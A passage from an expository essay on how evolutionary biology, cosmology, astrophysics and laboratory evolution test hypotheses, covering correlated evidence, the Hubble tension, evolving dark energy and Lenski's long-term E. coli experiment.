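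A few real exceptions remain. Chimpanzees and gorillas share at least one insertion at a position where humans have none. Biologists suppose that only some members of the ancestral population had the insertion, and that humans happened to inherit the version without it. This explanation could account for almost any exception, but it can be tested, because chance should group gorillas with humans about as often as with chimpanzees. Biologists check for this balance across whole genomes, and where they find a strong imbalance, they infer that ancestral species interbred.

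Chromosomes provide another line of evidence. Humans have 23 pairs, while chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans have 24. An ancestor that lost a whole chromosome would almost certainly not have survived, so if humans and apes have a common ancestor, two of its chromosomes probably joined. In 1991 researchers found the join in human chromosome 2. Repeated DNA sequences that normally occur at the tips of chromosomes lie head to head in its middle. The chromosome also has the remains of a second centromere, the region that helps pull chromosomes apart when a cell divides.

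The direct evidence for common descent is that the genes on the two halves of human chromosome 2 match those on two ape chromosomes. The fusion itself mainly removes a serious objection. Popular accounts often present it as direct proof, but it happened in the human line, and a separately created human lineage could also have begun with 24 pairs of chromosomes and had two of them join.

### Where to dig for Tiktaalik

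Fossils give another line of evidence that doesn't depend on DNA. In the late 1990s, palaeontologists knew of fish about 385 million years old with arm-like bones in their fins, and of limbed animals about 365 million years old. Neil Shubin, Edward Daeschler and Farish Jenkins reasoned that river deposits about 375 million years old should contain something in between. They used a map to locate such rocks in the Canadian Arctic, started digging in 1999, and discovered *Tiktaalik* in 2004. It had scales and fins like a fish, but also a neck, a flat head and wrist-like joints.

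Finding no such fossil would have been weak evidence against the claim that limbed animals descend from fish, since most digs find no important fossils even in the right rocks. Finding a fish with a wrist was much stronger evidence for the claim, because such an animal would be surprising otherwise.

In 2010 Grzegorz Niedźwiedzki and colleagues described footprints with toes from a quarry at Zachełmie in Poland. The tracks were about 18 million years older than the oldest known bones of limbed animals and about 10 million years older than the oldest known fish of *Tiktaalik*'s kind. Spencer Lucas, a specialist in fossil tracks, has disputed that animals with limbs made them. In 2025 a team that included Niedźwiedzki reported clawed footprints from Australia, about 355 million years old, and attributed them to amniotes, the group that includes reptiles, birds and mammals. These footprints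 are younger than *Tiktaalik* but about 35 million years older than the previous earliest evidence of amniotes. If amniotes did make them, limbed animals must have begun to diversify earlier than most palaeontologists had thought.

The Polish tracks, if real, mean that *Tiktaalik* was not the ancestor of all limbed animals. They also make its discovery less impressive as a successful prediction. Shubin's team chose its rocks on the assumption that limbs evolved between 385 and 365 million years ago, and the tracks suggest that limbs already existed by then. The dig succeeded partly because intermediate fish survived alongside their limbed relatives. Common descent allows this, and lungfish still live alongside land animals today. Footprints in rocks older than the first fish would be a much more serious problem for common descent.

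### What a common fault does to the arithmetic

Suppose a hypothesis predicts five results. Each has a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false, so each favours it by a likelihood ratio of 4. If the results are independent and all five come out positive, the ratios multiply:

$$4^5 = 1{,}024$$

Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a common fault, an error shared by all five lines of evidence, and that this fault makes all five positive whether or not the hypothesis is true. The ratio becomes

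$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8^5}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^5} = \frac{0.395}{0.100} \approx 3.9$$

Five results are then worth about as much as one result free of the fault. Further agreement doesn't help, as the table shows.

| Results, all positive | Likelihood ratio, no common fault | Likelihood ratio, 10% chance of a common fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 16 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 64 | 5.2 |
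| 5 | 1,024 | 3.9 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 2.0 |

After three positive results, each further positive lowers the ratio. Even if the hypothesis is true, five tests that work properly will all be positive only about a third of the time, and ten only about a tenth of the time, so a long run of positives suggests the fault. Four positives and one negative, with a ratio of 64, would be stronger evidence than five positives, because the negative result rules out this fault.

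Reducing the chance of a fault strengthens the evidence more than adding results does. If that chance were 1% instead of 10%, five positives would give a ratio of about 32. The ratio cannot exceed one divided by the probability of the fault. So if Theobald's method had even one chance in a million of favouring a common ancestor whether or not one existed, his result could not favour common ancestry by more than a million to one, far below the 10^2,860 to one he calculated.

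### How biologists look for common faults

Biologists once misplaced microsporidia on the tree of life because two lines of evidence shared a source of error. These single-celled parasites seemed to lack mitochondria, the structures that supply most eukaryotic cells with energy, and in the 1980s biologists took this as a sign that they had split from other eukaryotes before mitochondria appeared. A tree built from their genetic material also put them near the base of the eukaryotes. Microsporidia are now known to be relatives of fungi. Life as parasites had reduced their mitochondria to tiny remnants and made their genes change quickly, which led tree-building methods of the time to place their split too early. Biologists discovered the error by using genes that change more slowly and by finding genes of mitochondrial origin in the parasites.

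Contamination can produce the same false result for thousands of genes at once. In 2015 a US team reported that about a sixth of the genes of a tardigrade, a microscopic animal, had come from bacteria and other organisms. An Edinburgh-led team sequenced the same species and concluded that most of these genes belonged to microbes in the sample. Much of the foreign DNA was present in different amounts from the animal's own, which would not happen if it were part of the same genome. Repeating the work in a second laboratory with its own animals is a good check because its samples are unlikely to contain the same microbes.

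Gene transfer usually makes lines of evidence disagree, since a transferred gene has a different history from its neighbours. Biologists look for it by building a tree for each gene and checking for trees that conflict. But gene transfer could also create false agreement, if a useful gene spread between lineages that had originated separately. Theobald found that a model with several different trees fitted his 23 proteins much better than a model with one shared tree. De Oliveira Martins and Posada think he could have made a stronger argument by measuring how closely the proteins' trees agreed, as Penny's team had done.

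Biologists check for convergence by comparing parts of the genome that natural selection affects differently. A tree built from prestin, a protein that helps mammals hear high-pitched sounds, groups dolphins with echolocating bats. A tree built from silent changes in the same gene, which don't alter the protein, groups dolphins with their usual relatives. This check is harder to run on the genetic code, the nearly universal set of rules by which cells translate DNA into proteins. Many biologists regard the code as the best evidence for a single origin, because they think its details are mostly accidental. Theobald notes that some parts of it may instead follow from chemical attraction between amino acids and the sequences that encode them. In that case, separate origins could have led to similar codes, and nobody has a model good enough to estimate how probable that is.

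### When varied evidence confirms less

These checks assume that evidence from different sources is worth more than repeated evidence from one source. In 2002 the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that this is not always true. In a simple version of their model, a reliable instrument gives a positive report only if the hypothesis is true. An unreliable one gives a positive report with probability $a$ regardless. Let $\rho$ be the probability that an instrument is reliable. For two positive reports, the likelihood ratios are

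$$\text{same instrument: } 1+\frac{\rho}{(1-\rho)a^2} \qquad\qquad \text{two instruments: } \left(1+\frac{\rho}{(1-\rho)a}\right)^2$$

If $\rho$ and $a$ are both 0.2, two positive reports from the same instrument give a likelihood ratio of 7.25, while one from each of two instruments gives only 5.06. An unreliable instrument would rarely give two positive reports, so getting two from the same instrument is good evidence that it works. If $\rho$ and $a$ are both 0.6, the ratio is about 5.2 for one instrument and 12.3 for two, so using two instruments gives stronger evidence. In general, using the same instrument twice gives stronger evidence when $2(1-a)(1-\rho)$ is greater than 1.

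This result depends on unreliable instruments giving random answers. In 2013 the philosopher François Claveau pointed out that unreliable sources are often biased in one direction instead, and that varied evidence then regains its advantage over evidence from completely dependent sources. In the model, an instrument with such a bias always gives a positive report, so $a$ is 1 and repeating the test adds nothing. The alignment programs in the simulations of Theobald's test behaved like this, pushing every data set towards a common ancestor. Claveau also found that when sources are only partly independent, making them more independent does not always strengthen the confirmation.

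## One universe: tests in cosmology and astrophysics

Biologists who suspect that one gene has misled them can check another gene or another species. Cosmologists study the universe as a whole and have only one, so even a better telescope won't let them compare it with others to learn how unusual it is.

### One sky

The cosmic microwave background is the oldest light anyone can observe. It dates from when the universe was about 380,000 years old and had cooled enough for atoms to form. It now arrives from every direction at about 2.7 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), with variations of about one part in 100,000 across the sky. Cosmologists compare these variations with their standard model, ΛCDM. According to *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), the universe in this model is 4.9% ordinary matter, 26.8% unseen "cold dark matter" and 68.3% dark energy, which makes the expansion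 of space accelerate.

Cosmologists sort the variations by size with a number $l$, where patches for a given $l$ are roughly $180/l$ degrees across. No theory fixes where the hot and cold patches lie. It gives only their average strength at each size, $C_l$, over all the skies that the same laws could produce. Our sky is one random draw from that set, as *Methods for CMB map analysis* (2024) explains, and at each $l$ it contains only $2l+1$ independent patterns to average over. Even a perfect instrument therefore leaves a fractional uncertainty of

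$$\frac{\Delta C_l}{C_l} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{2l+1}}$$

This limit is called cosmic variance. At $l=2$, where patches span about a quarter of the sky, there are five patterns and the uncertainty is $\sqrt{2/5}$, or 63%. It falls to 31% at $l=10$ and 3.2% at $l=1000$. (The lecture notes *Calculation of Cosmic Background Radiation Anisotropies and Implications*, which derive the formula, print 0.3% for $l=1000$. Cosmologists can reach 0.3% there, but only by averaging about 100 neighbouring values of $l$.)

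The limit matters in practice because the measured strength at $l=2$ is only about a fifth of what the standard model predicts. A universe that obeys the model would produce a value this low about 5% of the time. Observing another sky would help test whether the model fails on the largest scales, but we have only one. In 1997 the physicists Marc Kamionkowski and Abraham Loeb proposed a partial solution, which is to measure the polarisation of background light scattered by distant clusters of galaxies. That polarisation carries information about the sky as seen from the clusters. Nobody has yet measured it well enough to help.

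### Predictions that came first

In 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman calculated that a hot early universe should have left radiation with a present temperature of about 5 K. Victor Alpher (2014) complains in *Ralph A. Alpher, George Antonovich Gamow* that later writers have often credited the prediction to the pair's better-known colleague George Gamow. The prediction had little effect at the time. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Labs found the radiation by accident, as an excess of 3.5 ± 1.0 K in their antenna, and published the measurement in 1965. According to *Historical Aspects of Post-1850 Cosmology* (2014), the Princeton physicists who explained it had not heard of the 1948 paper. The radiation fitted a hot early universe and contradicted the steady-state theory, in which the universe had always looked much the same.

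The closeness of the predicted 5 K to the measured 2.7 K is less impressive than it seems. *The Cosmic Microwave Background* recounts that Gamow and his collaborators published estimates between 3 and 50 K over the following decade. *Understanding Big Bang Nucleosynthesis* (2021) calls the 5 K figure a happy coincidence, because Alpher and Herman used a ratio of matter to radiation at which the early universe would have made almost no atomic nuclei. Rival explanations could also produce a similar number. *Observational Cosmology*, a sceptical review, cites an 1896 estimate that starlight alone would keep space at 6.1 K.

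The spectrum separates these explanations much better than the temperature does. A hot, dense early universe should have left radiation with the exact spectrum of a body at a single temperature, whereas a mixture of light from stars of many temperatures should have a different spectrum. The COBE satellite measured the spectrum in 1990 and found no detectable deviation from that of a body at a single temperature.

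The second prediction was more detailed. In 1970 James Peebles and Jer Yu in the United States, and Rashid Sunyaev and Yakov Zel'dovich in the Soviet Union, worked out how sound waves would have affected the early universe. Gravity pulled matter into dense regions, and the pressure of light pushed it out again. Waves that were at an extreme of this cycle when the light escaped left the strongest variations, so a graph of $C_l$ against $l$ should show a series of peaks. COBE could measure the variations well only up to about $l=20$, according to *Update on the Physics of the Cosmic Microwave Background (2015-2025)* (2026). In 2000 two balloon experiments, BOOMERanG and MAXIMA, mapped the first peak at about $l=200$, and researchers reported further peaks the next year.

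The main rival theory attributed the first lumps of matter to cosmic strings, thread-like defects left over from the early universe. Strings would have stirred matter at random times and blurred the peaks together, so a clear series of peaks gave a high likelihood ratio against them. The 1970 calculations did not correctly predict the height of the peaks, because they included only ordinary matter and implied larger variations than observers could find. Cosmologists added cold dark matter in the early 1980s partly to solve this problem, since its gravity lets galaxies grow from smaller variations.

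Some ideas about the early universe make no prediction so open to refutation. In 2014 the cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk wrote in *Nature* that theorists should be able to name the evidence that would make them give up a theory. According to Templeton Ideas, their targets included string theory and the hypothesis that ours is one of many universes. The calculation of the peaks meets their standard, because a smooth curve would have refuted it.

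### One density, measured twice

Cosmologists can also measure the amount of ordinary matter through two kinds of physics. In the first few minutes after the Big Bang, nuclear reactions turned protons and neutrons into deuterium (heavy hydrogen), then most of that into helium. The more ordinary matter there was, the more completely the deuterium burned. Astronomers measure the remaining deuterium in distant gas clouds in front of bright quasars, the luminous centres of some galaxies, and find about 2.5 deuterium atoms for every 100,000 hydrogen atoms.

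The second method uses the relative heights of the peaks. Extra ordinary matter makes the sound waves heavier, which strengthens the compressions relative to the expansions and so raises the odd-numbered peaks compared with the even ones.

| Method | Age of the universe it depends on | Density of ordinary matter ($\Omega_b h^2$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deuterium | A few minutes | 0.02233 ± 0.00036 |
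| Microwave background (Planck satellite) | 380,000 years | 0.02237 ± 0.00015 |

Both values are fractions of the density that would make space geometrically flat, scaled so that they don't depend on the disputed expansion rate. Either one corresponds to about one hydrogen atom per four cubic metres of space today.

The deuterium figure comes from LUNA, an underground laboratory in Italy that measured in 2020 how fast deuterium fuses with protons. Cosmologists who had used a theoretical rate got a density of about 0.0217, noticeably below the Planck value. LUNA's result could have confirmed this mismatch but instead removed most of it. A French-led group then combined the same measurement with different estimates for other reactions and still found a disagreement of 1.8 standard deviations. The agreement is therefore good, but it partly depends on nuclear data that physicists haven't settled.

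The predicted amount of lithium does not match observations. At this density, the early universe should have made about five lithium atoms for every ten billion hydrogen atoms, but the oldest stars in our galaxy contain about a third of that. The stars may have destroyed some of their lithium by mixing it down into hotter layers, though it is hard to explain why so many different stars would lose the same fraction. New particles could have interfered with the nuclear reactions, but most such proposals also change the predicted amount of deuterium, which spoils the agreement in the table.

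### Hiding the answer from the analyst

A researcher who knows which answer to expect may look for mistakes only until that answer appears. The history of the Hubble constant, the universe's present rate of expansion, suggests how large the resulting errors can be. Through the 1970s and 1980s, Allan Sandage and his collaborators kept finding a value near 50 kilometers per second per megaparsec, while Gérard de Vaucouleurs kept finding one near 100. Each side published error margins that excluded the other's value, and the modern value lies between the two.

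In a blind analysis, analysts fix their methods before they see the result. For example, a computer may add the same secret number to every estimate, so that the analysts can see whether two subsets of the data agree but not what value they agree on. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind analysis by the Dark Energy Survey. The team kept the cosmological results hidden until it had settled its analysis choices and finished its robustness tests, and changed nothing after that.

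Bonnie Zhang and colleagues used blind analysis to measure the Hubble constant in 2017. They reanalysed the data behind a 2011 measurement of 73.8 by Adam Riess's team and hid their own value until after the first round of peer review. Their value was 72.5, which is evidence that a preference for high numbers had not produced the original result. But their uncertainty was 4.4%, compared with the published 3.3%, so their result was weaker evidence of a conflict with other ways of measuring the constant.

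Physicists can also test their methods by hiding a false signal in their data. In September 2010 the detectors of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations picked up what looked like gravitational waves, ripples in space from two colliding stars or black holes. The researchers analysed the event for six months and drafted a paper. In March 2011 the leaders opened an envelope revealing that a few colleagues had inserted the signal. The exercise showed that the team could detect such a signal and judge its strength correctly. When a real one arrived in 2015, the researchers first checked that nobody was running another test.

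Blinding helps prevent analysts from letting the result influence their choices, but it doesn't protect against a faulty calibration.

### The Hubble constant

Astronomers measure the Hubble constant in kilometres per second per megaparsec (about 3.26 million light years). The local method, called the distance ladder, starts with a few nearby galaxies whose distances are known from geometry. Astronomers use these to calibrate pulsating stars called Cepheids, then use Cepheids to calibrate Type Ia supernovae, explosions of nearly uniform brightness that are visible much further away. *The Local Distance Network* (Casertano, Anand and colleagues, 2025) combined many such measurements into a value of 73.50 ± 0.81.

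In the other method, cosmologists fit the standard model to the peaks in the microwave background and calculate how fast the universe should be expanding now. The Planck satellite's data give 67.4 ± 0.5. The gap of 6.1 is about 6.4 times the combined uncertainty, far too large for chance. *How Serious Is the Universe's Expansion Problem?* (Lee, 2026) reports that scientists disagree about whether a mistake or unknown physics is responsible.

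People who suspect a measurement error look for a step in the distance ladder that they can replace. Some suspected that light from neighbouring stars had contaminated the Hubble telescope's images of Cepheids. The sharper James Webb telescope can separate those stars, and Telecinco's *La NASA confirma que el universo se expande más rápido* (2026) reports that it confirmed Hubble's measurements. Wendy Freedman's group replaced the Cepheids with other kinds of star and got about 70.4, with an uncertainty of nearly 2. Riess's team attributes the lower value mainly to the small number of supernovae in Freedman's sample.

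All versions of the ladder that end in supernovae could still share a fault. *Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant* (2026) calls for two checks before anyone trusts a 1% measurement. Several types of star should give distances to the same galaxies that agree to within about 0.5%, and researchers should establish the true brightness of the supernovae independently of the first check.

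People who suspect new physics have to change the other number, which holds only if the standard model is right. They usually try to shorten the distance that sound travelled before atoms formed, so that the peaks would imply a faster expansion today. Exame's *Por que a expansão do Universo não 'fecha a conta'?* (2026) describes a recent attempt by Karsten Jedamzik and colleagues, who simulated weak magnetic fields in the early universe. In the simulations, the fields clumped the matter, so atoms formed sooner. The data favour such fields, but too weakly to confirm them. Khandelwal, Capistrano and Kumar argue in *Dark energy reversal cannot close the universe's expansion gap* that another proposal, in which dark energy once pulled inward and then reversed, does not close the gap.

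Astronomers can also test other consequences of such new physics. A universe with the standard ingredients that expands at 67.4 km/s/Mpc is about 13.8 billion years old, but at 73.5 km/s/Mpc it would be only about 12.7 billion. *The Oldest Stars in the Galaxy Just Weighed In* (Thompson, 2026) reports on a study of more than 150,000 ancient stars, the oldest of which match the age that the standard model implies. This counts against explanations that need a younger universe. However, stellar ages depend on models of stars, and an error of a billion years could change this conclusion.

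Methods that use neither the ladder nor the background could decide between the two rival values. Gravitational waves from colliding neutron stars give the distance to the collision directly. The first such collision detected, in 2017, gave a Hubble constant of 70, with a range of about 62 to 82 that includes both values. *Astronomers Use a Neutron Star Merger to Measure Cosmic Expansion* (Williams 2026) describes an attempt to improve this measurement by adding telescope data.

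A cluster of galaxies can also bend a supernova's light into several images that arrive at different times, and the delay depends on the expansion rate. Astronomers predicted that another image of a supernova named Refsdal would appear, and it did in December 2015. Its delay gave an expansion rate of about 65 to 67, with an uncertainty of about 4. The next opportunity is a supernova named Athena, which astronomers expect to reappear by early March 2027, according to the Russian news report *«Хаббл» совершил 200 000-й виток вокруг Земли* (2026).

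### Whether dark energy is changing

In the standard model, dark energy has a constant density. Cosmologists test this with $w$, the ratio of its pressure to its density, which is exactly −1 for a constant. They usually allow it to change in a straight line:

$$w(a) = w_0 + w_a(1-a)$$

Here $a$ is the size of the universe relative to today, so $a=1$ now and $a=0.5$ when distances were half as large. A cosmological constant requires $w_0=-1$ and $w_a=0$.

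The challenge to the constant came from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona, a separate project from the Dark Energy Survey. The sound waves that made the peaks also left galaxies slightly more likely to be about 490 million light years apart. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) explains how DESI uses this separation as a ruler. The separation's apparent size at different distances shows how fast space was expanding at different times.

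Researchers report how many standard deviations the data lie from what a constant dark energy predicts. If dark energy were constant, data at least three standard deviations off would arise about 1 time in 370. Physicists usually wait for five, or about 1 in 1.7 million, before they claim a discovery. The table combines the 2025 DESI figures reported in Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* with later results.

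| Data | Standard deviations from a constant |
| --- | --- |
| DESI alone | 2.3 |
| DESI and microwave background | 3.1 |
| The same plus supernovae (2025) | 2.8 to 4.2, depending on the supernova catalogue |
| The same with recalibrated Dark Energy Survey supernovae | 3.2 |
| All Dark Energy Survey data, DESI and microwave background (2026) | 3.0 |
| The same without supernovae | 2.6 |

The highest figure, 4.2, depended on the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae. In 2024 George Efstathiou of Cambridge had argued that the brightnesses of the survey's nearby and distant supernovae were inconsistent by about 4%, enough to imitate a change in dark energy. The survey team answered that most of this offset came from better modelling. The team later recalibrated the data, which lowered the figure to 3.2 and raised the corresponding chance from about 1 in 37,000 to about 1 in 700. *Study of dynamical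 dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) applied the straight line and four alternatives to the recalibrated data and got figures between 2.1 and 3.7.

Defenders of the result reply that it doesn't depend on any one kind of data. Abbott and colleagues removed each kind in turn, and the deviation stayed between 2.3 and 3.2, always in the same direction. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reports that a new compilation also departs from constant dark energy, though in a slightly different direction. But Space Daily reports that a more precise DESI result in July 2026 moved one piece of the evidence back towards the standard model.

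Removing one kind of data at a time shows that the supernova calibration can't be the whole explanation, but it would not expose a wrong assumption that all the kinds of data share.

Efstathiou told Schilling that the claimed chance of a fluke was 1 in 50,000, and that he was even more confident that the interpretation was wrong. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told him she was "very convinced". They could disagree this much even if they accepted the same numbers, because the chance of a fluke is not a likelihood ratio. At three standard deviations, the best-fitting values of $w_0$ and $w_a$ make the data about 370 times as probable as a cosmological constant does. But nobody had predicted those values. Averaging over all the values that Abbott and colleagues allowed in advance, as Steele and Werndl do for climate models, reduces the ratio to roughly 1, if $w_0$ and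 $w_a$ are as closely correlated as in similar fits. A theorist who had expected values within the tenth of that range around the best fit would get a ratio closer to 8.

The fitted values also conflict with the simplest theories of changing dark energy, in which $w$ can't cross −1. Abbott and colleagues' best fit, $w_0=-0.82$ and $w_a=-0.63$, puts $w$ at −0.82 today and about −1.14 when distances in the universe were half as large. Someone who trusts those theories will suspect the data, but Heymans finds a cosmological constant unsatisfactory anyway, because no one can explain where it comes from.

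More data should help. The first dark energy results from DESI's full five-year survey are expected in 2027, according to SOMMa's *DESI Completes Planned 3D Map of the Universe and Continues Exploring*. *Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* (2026) cites a projection that DESI and the microwave background alone will reach only 3.9 standard deviations, even if the survey is extended. It proposes using DESI to follow up supernovae from the new Rubin Observatory in Chile to pass five standard deviations.

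The far future of the universe depends on whether dark energy is constant. Matter thins out as space expands, but a constant dark energy would not, so it would dominate for ever and the expansion would keep accelerating until distant galaxies were out of sight. If dark energy weakens, the acceleration should stop. On the best-fitting line, $w$ rises above −1/3 once distances are about 77% larger than today, and above that value dark energy no longer accelerates the expansion. If dark energy then became negative, gravity would reverse the expansion and the universe would collapse in a "Big Crunch".

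The data can't show which of these will happen. Cosmologists chose the straight line as a convenient description of the past, and if they extend it far enough, $w$ grows without limit, which is physically meaningless. Dark energy never becomes negative on that line, so a collapse requires a further theory of what dark energy is. Two theories can fit every galaxy that DESI has mapped and still predict opposite endings, just as two climate models can match the past century and give different projections for the next.

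### Many stars in place of one life

Astrophysicists have the same trouble with time, since a star like the Sun lasts about ten billion years. But they can observe billions of stars, so they study stars at different stages instead of following one star from beginning to end.

If stars of one kind spend ten billion years burning hydrogen in their cores and one billion as red giants, a large and steady population should contain about ten hydrogen burners for each giant. Counting stars can therefore test how long a model says each stage lasts, but it can't reveal the order of the stages. In the 1910s Henry Norris Russell arranged the known types of star into a life story in which giants shrank, heated up, and then slowly cooled and faded along what is now called the main sequence. The types were correct, but stars in fact barely move along that sequence while they burn hydrogen, and they become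 giants afterwards.

Star clusters helped correct the order. All the stars in a cluster formed at about the same time, and heavier stars burn out sooner, so the heaviest stars still burning hydrogen should be lighter in older clusters. A model must fit clusters of different ages with the same physics. Comparing stars of different ages, instead of watching one star age, still assumes that stars born long ago behaved like those born recently. This is only roughly true, because early stars contained smaller amounts of heavy elements.

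Rare events leave fewer substitutes for repeated experiments. In theory, when the core of a massive star collapses, about 99% of the energy escapes as neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. In 1986 Adam Burrows and James Lattimer calculated that the burst should last for seconds, because the collapsed core is dense enough to trap even neutrinos for a while. On 23 February 1987 light from a supernova in a small neighbouring galaxy reached Earth. A few hours before anyone saw the star brighten, detectors in Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union had recorded about two dozen neutrinos within about 13 seconds. The duration, the energies of the particles and the total energy were all close to what the theory predicted. Physicists had built the Japanese and American detectors to look for proton decay, not to test this prediction.

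The two dozen neutrinos could not show how the collapse makes the outer star explode, and theorists are still working on that. The star was a blue supergiant, although most theorists had expected red supergiants to explode. A detector under Mont Blanc recorded five neutrino-like events nearly five hours before the other detections, and most physicists treat them as noise. Our galaxy produces only one or two supernovae a century, so a better test may not come for decades.

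### Two forecasts with dates

In 2017 Lawrence Molnar of Calvin College in Michigan forecast that two stars would merge around early 2022, in an explosion visible to the naked eye. The pair, KIC 9832227, orbited so closely that the stars touched, and the 11-hour orbit seemed to be shortening at an increasing rate. Another pair, V1309 Scorpii, had behaved the same way before merging in 2008.

In 2018 Quentin Socia and colleagues at San Diego State University checked the forecast against observations from 2003 that Molnar had not used. The eclipse times did not match his curve. They traced the error to a published time for the 1999 data that was wrong by 12 hours. Because the orbit takes about 11 hours, the mistake shifted an eclipse by about one hour, enough to make a slightly irregular orbit look as if the stars were spiraling together. Molnar accepted the correction, and the stars did not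 merge in 2022. Socia's team had in effect run an out-of-sample test on existing data, four years before the predicted merger.

The other forecast concerns T Coronae Borealis, a dead star that pulls gas from a red giant until the gas explodes. Astronomers recorded eruptions in 1866 and 1946, and people may have seen earlier ones in 1217 and 1787. The star dimmed about a year before the 1946 eruption. When it dimmed again in 2023, some astronomers forecast an eruption as early as February 2024, as *A 'new' star could finally appear in the night sky this week* recounts. That date and several later ones passed without an eruption.

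EarthSky's *When will the Blaze Star erupt?* (2026) reported that astronomers were still waiting on 3 November 2026, about a year after the date suggested by the interval between the last two eruptions. Like the Parkfield forecast, this one is based on a short series, and only one interval in it is well recorded. An eruption in 2027 would fit a cycle of about 80 years, but the claim that the dimming gives a year's warning would still have failed. In *Why hasn't the 'Blaze Star' exploded yet?*, the astrophysicist Elizabeth Hays says she would be only a little surprised if the star reached 2030 without erupting.

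## Experiments at small scale: evolution in the laboratory

Astronomers can't make a star explode, but biologists can observe evolution quickly by studying organisms that reproduce within hours. Bacteria can go through more generations in one year than people have since the beginning of farming. Biologists can therefore watch evolution many times and restart it from a chosen point. They still have to show that what they learn from bacteria in flasks holds elsewhere.

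### Twelve flasks

Richard Lenski, then at the University of California, Irvine, started the Long-Term Evolution Experiment on 24 February 1988, according to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*. He filled 12 flasks with populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all grown from the same ancestral strain. Every day since, apart from some long pauses, someone has moved 1% of each population into a fresh flask with a little glucose. The bacteria multiply 100-fold, or about 6.6 doublings, before the next transfer.

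Every 500 generations, or 75 days, the laboratory freezes samples of each population at −80°C. The bacteria survive freezing, so researchers can thaw an ancestor and compare it with its descendants. The samples also let the laboratory recover from accidents. The Barrick laboratory's *80,000 Generations* notes that one population, Ara−3, is 2,500 generations behind most of the others because of past contamination.

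Jeffrey Barrick (2025) reported in *LTEE Updates* that his team restarted the experiment at Michigan State University on 10 September 2025, at 82,000 generations, and froze the 82,500-generation samples that November. If the transfers have continued without interruption, the count reached about 84,500 in early October 2026.

To measure fitness, researchers put an evolved population and its ancestor in the same flask and count both before and after they grow. Half the populations carry a harmless mutation that turns their colonies white instead of red, so researchers can tell the competitors apart. Fitness is the evolved population's growth rate divided by the ancestor's. A fitness of 1.5 means the evolved bacteria double three times while the ancestor doubles twice.

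### A curve with a ceiling and a curve without one

*What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017) describes how fitness rose in jumps for the first 2,000 generations or so, as mutations with large benefits took over. Later gains were much smaller. The bacteria may have been approaching the best possible design for life in the flask, or improvements may only have been getting harder to find.

In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves for fitness $w$ after $t$ generations:

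$$\text{hyperbola: } w = 1 + \frac{at}{t+b} \qquad\qquad \text{power law: } w = (\alpha t + 1)^{\beta}$$

The hyperbola cannot rise above $1+a$, whereas the power law slows down but has no upper limit. The best fit to 50,000 generations of data gave $a=0.7007$ and $b=4431$ for the hyperbola, and $\alpha=0.00515$ and $\beta=0.0950$ for the power law. The table shows the fitness each curve gives.

| Generation | Hyperbola | Power law |
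| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The hyperbola and the power law stay within about 0.06 of each other for the first 50,000 generations. Each has two adjustable numbers, which is enough to match a steep rise followed by a bend. The power law's gains shrink more slowly. Late in the experiment, doubling the elapsed time cuts its rate of gain to about half, while the hyperbola's falls to roughly a quarter. That difference is hard to see in 20,000 generations of noisy measurements, but it grows over time.

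Wiser's team therefore fitted both curves to only the early data, for example the first 20,000 generations, and compared their predictions with the measurements up to generation 50,000. The hyperbola consistently underestimated the later gains, while the power law predicted them accurately. But the team already had the later measurements, so seismologists would call this a pseudo-prospective test.

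A better test came when the bacteria reached 60,000 generations. For *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015), Lenski, Wiser and colleagues ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations. They left out the other three because the standard method no longer worked on them.

| Generations | Gain under hyperbola | Gain under power law | Observed gain |
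| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Whole period | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

Only the middle row covers generations that were not used to fit the curves. Judging by the spread among the nine populations, the result in that row is about 50 times as probable under the power law as under the hyperbola. But the power law also predicted too little improvement in every row, and over the whole period the shortfall just reached statistical significance.

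Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the 2013 data and found that the power law fit only slightly better than the hyperbola, explaining 70.1% of the variation in the individual measurements against 68.2%. The original paper had reported much closer fits because it compared the curves with averages over the populations, which hide most of the scatter. When Fink and Manhart calculated fitness per daily cycle instead of per generation, the power law still fit better, although the two measures ranked the 12 populations differently at almost every time point.

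It is less clear why the gains shrink. Wiser's team proposed that lineages with different beneficial mutations hinder each other, and that each mutation helps less in bacteria that are already fit. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing curve alone does little to distinguish between such explanations, because even models in which mutations don't affect one another's benefits can produce one. Short experiments can't even distinguish between the curves. In yeast that evolved for about 500 generations, the data could not rule out any of the models compared in *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* (2018).

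The power law can't hold forever, because no cell can divide infinitely fast. Lenski and colleagues reply that even after millions more generations, it predicts growth rates that some bacteria already reach. This makes the extrapolation possible but doesn't show that it is right. The data are evidence against one particular curve with a ceiling, but one with a higher ceiling, approached more slowly, might fit as well as the power law. The safest conclusion is that the bacteria were still improving after 60,000 generations in an unchanging environment, which many biologists had not expected.

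### Replaying the past from the freezer

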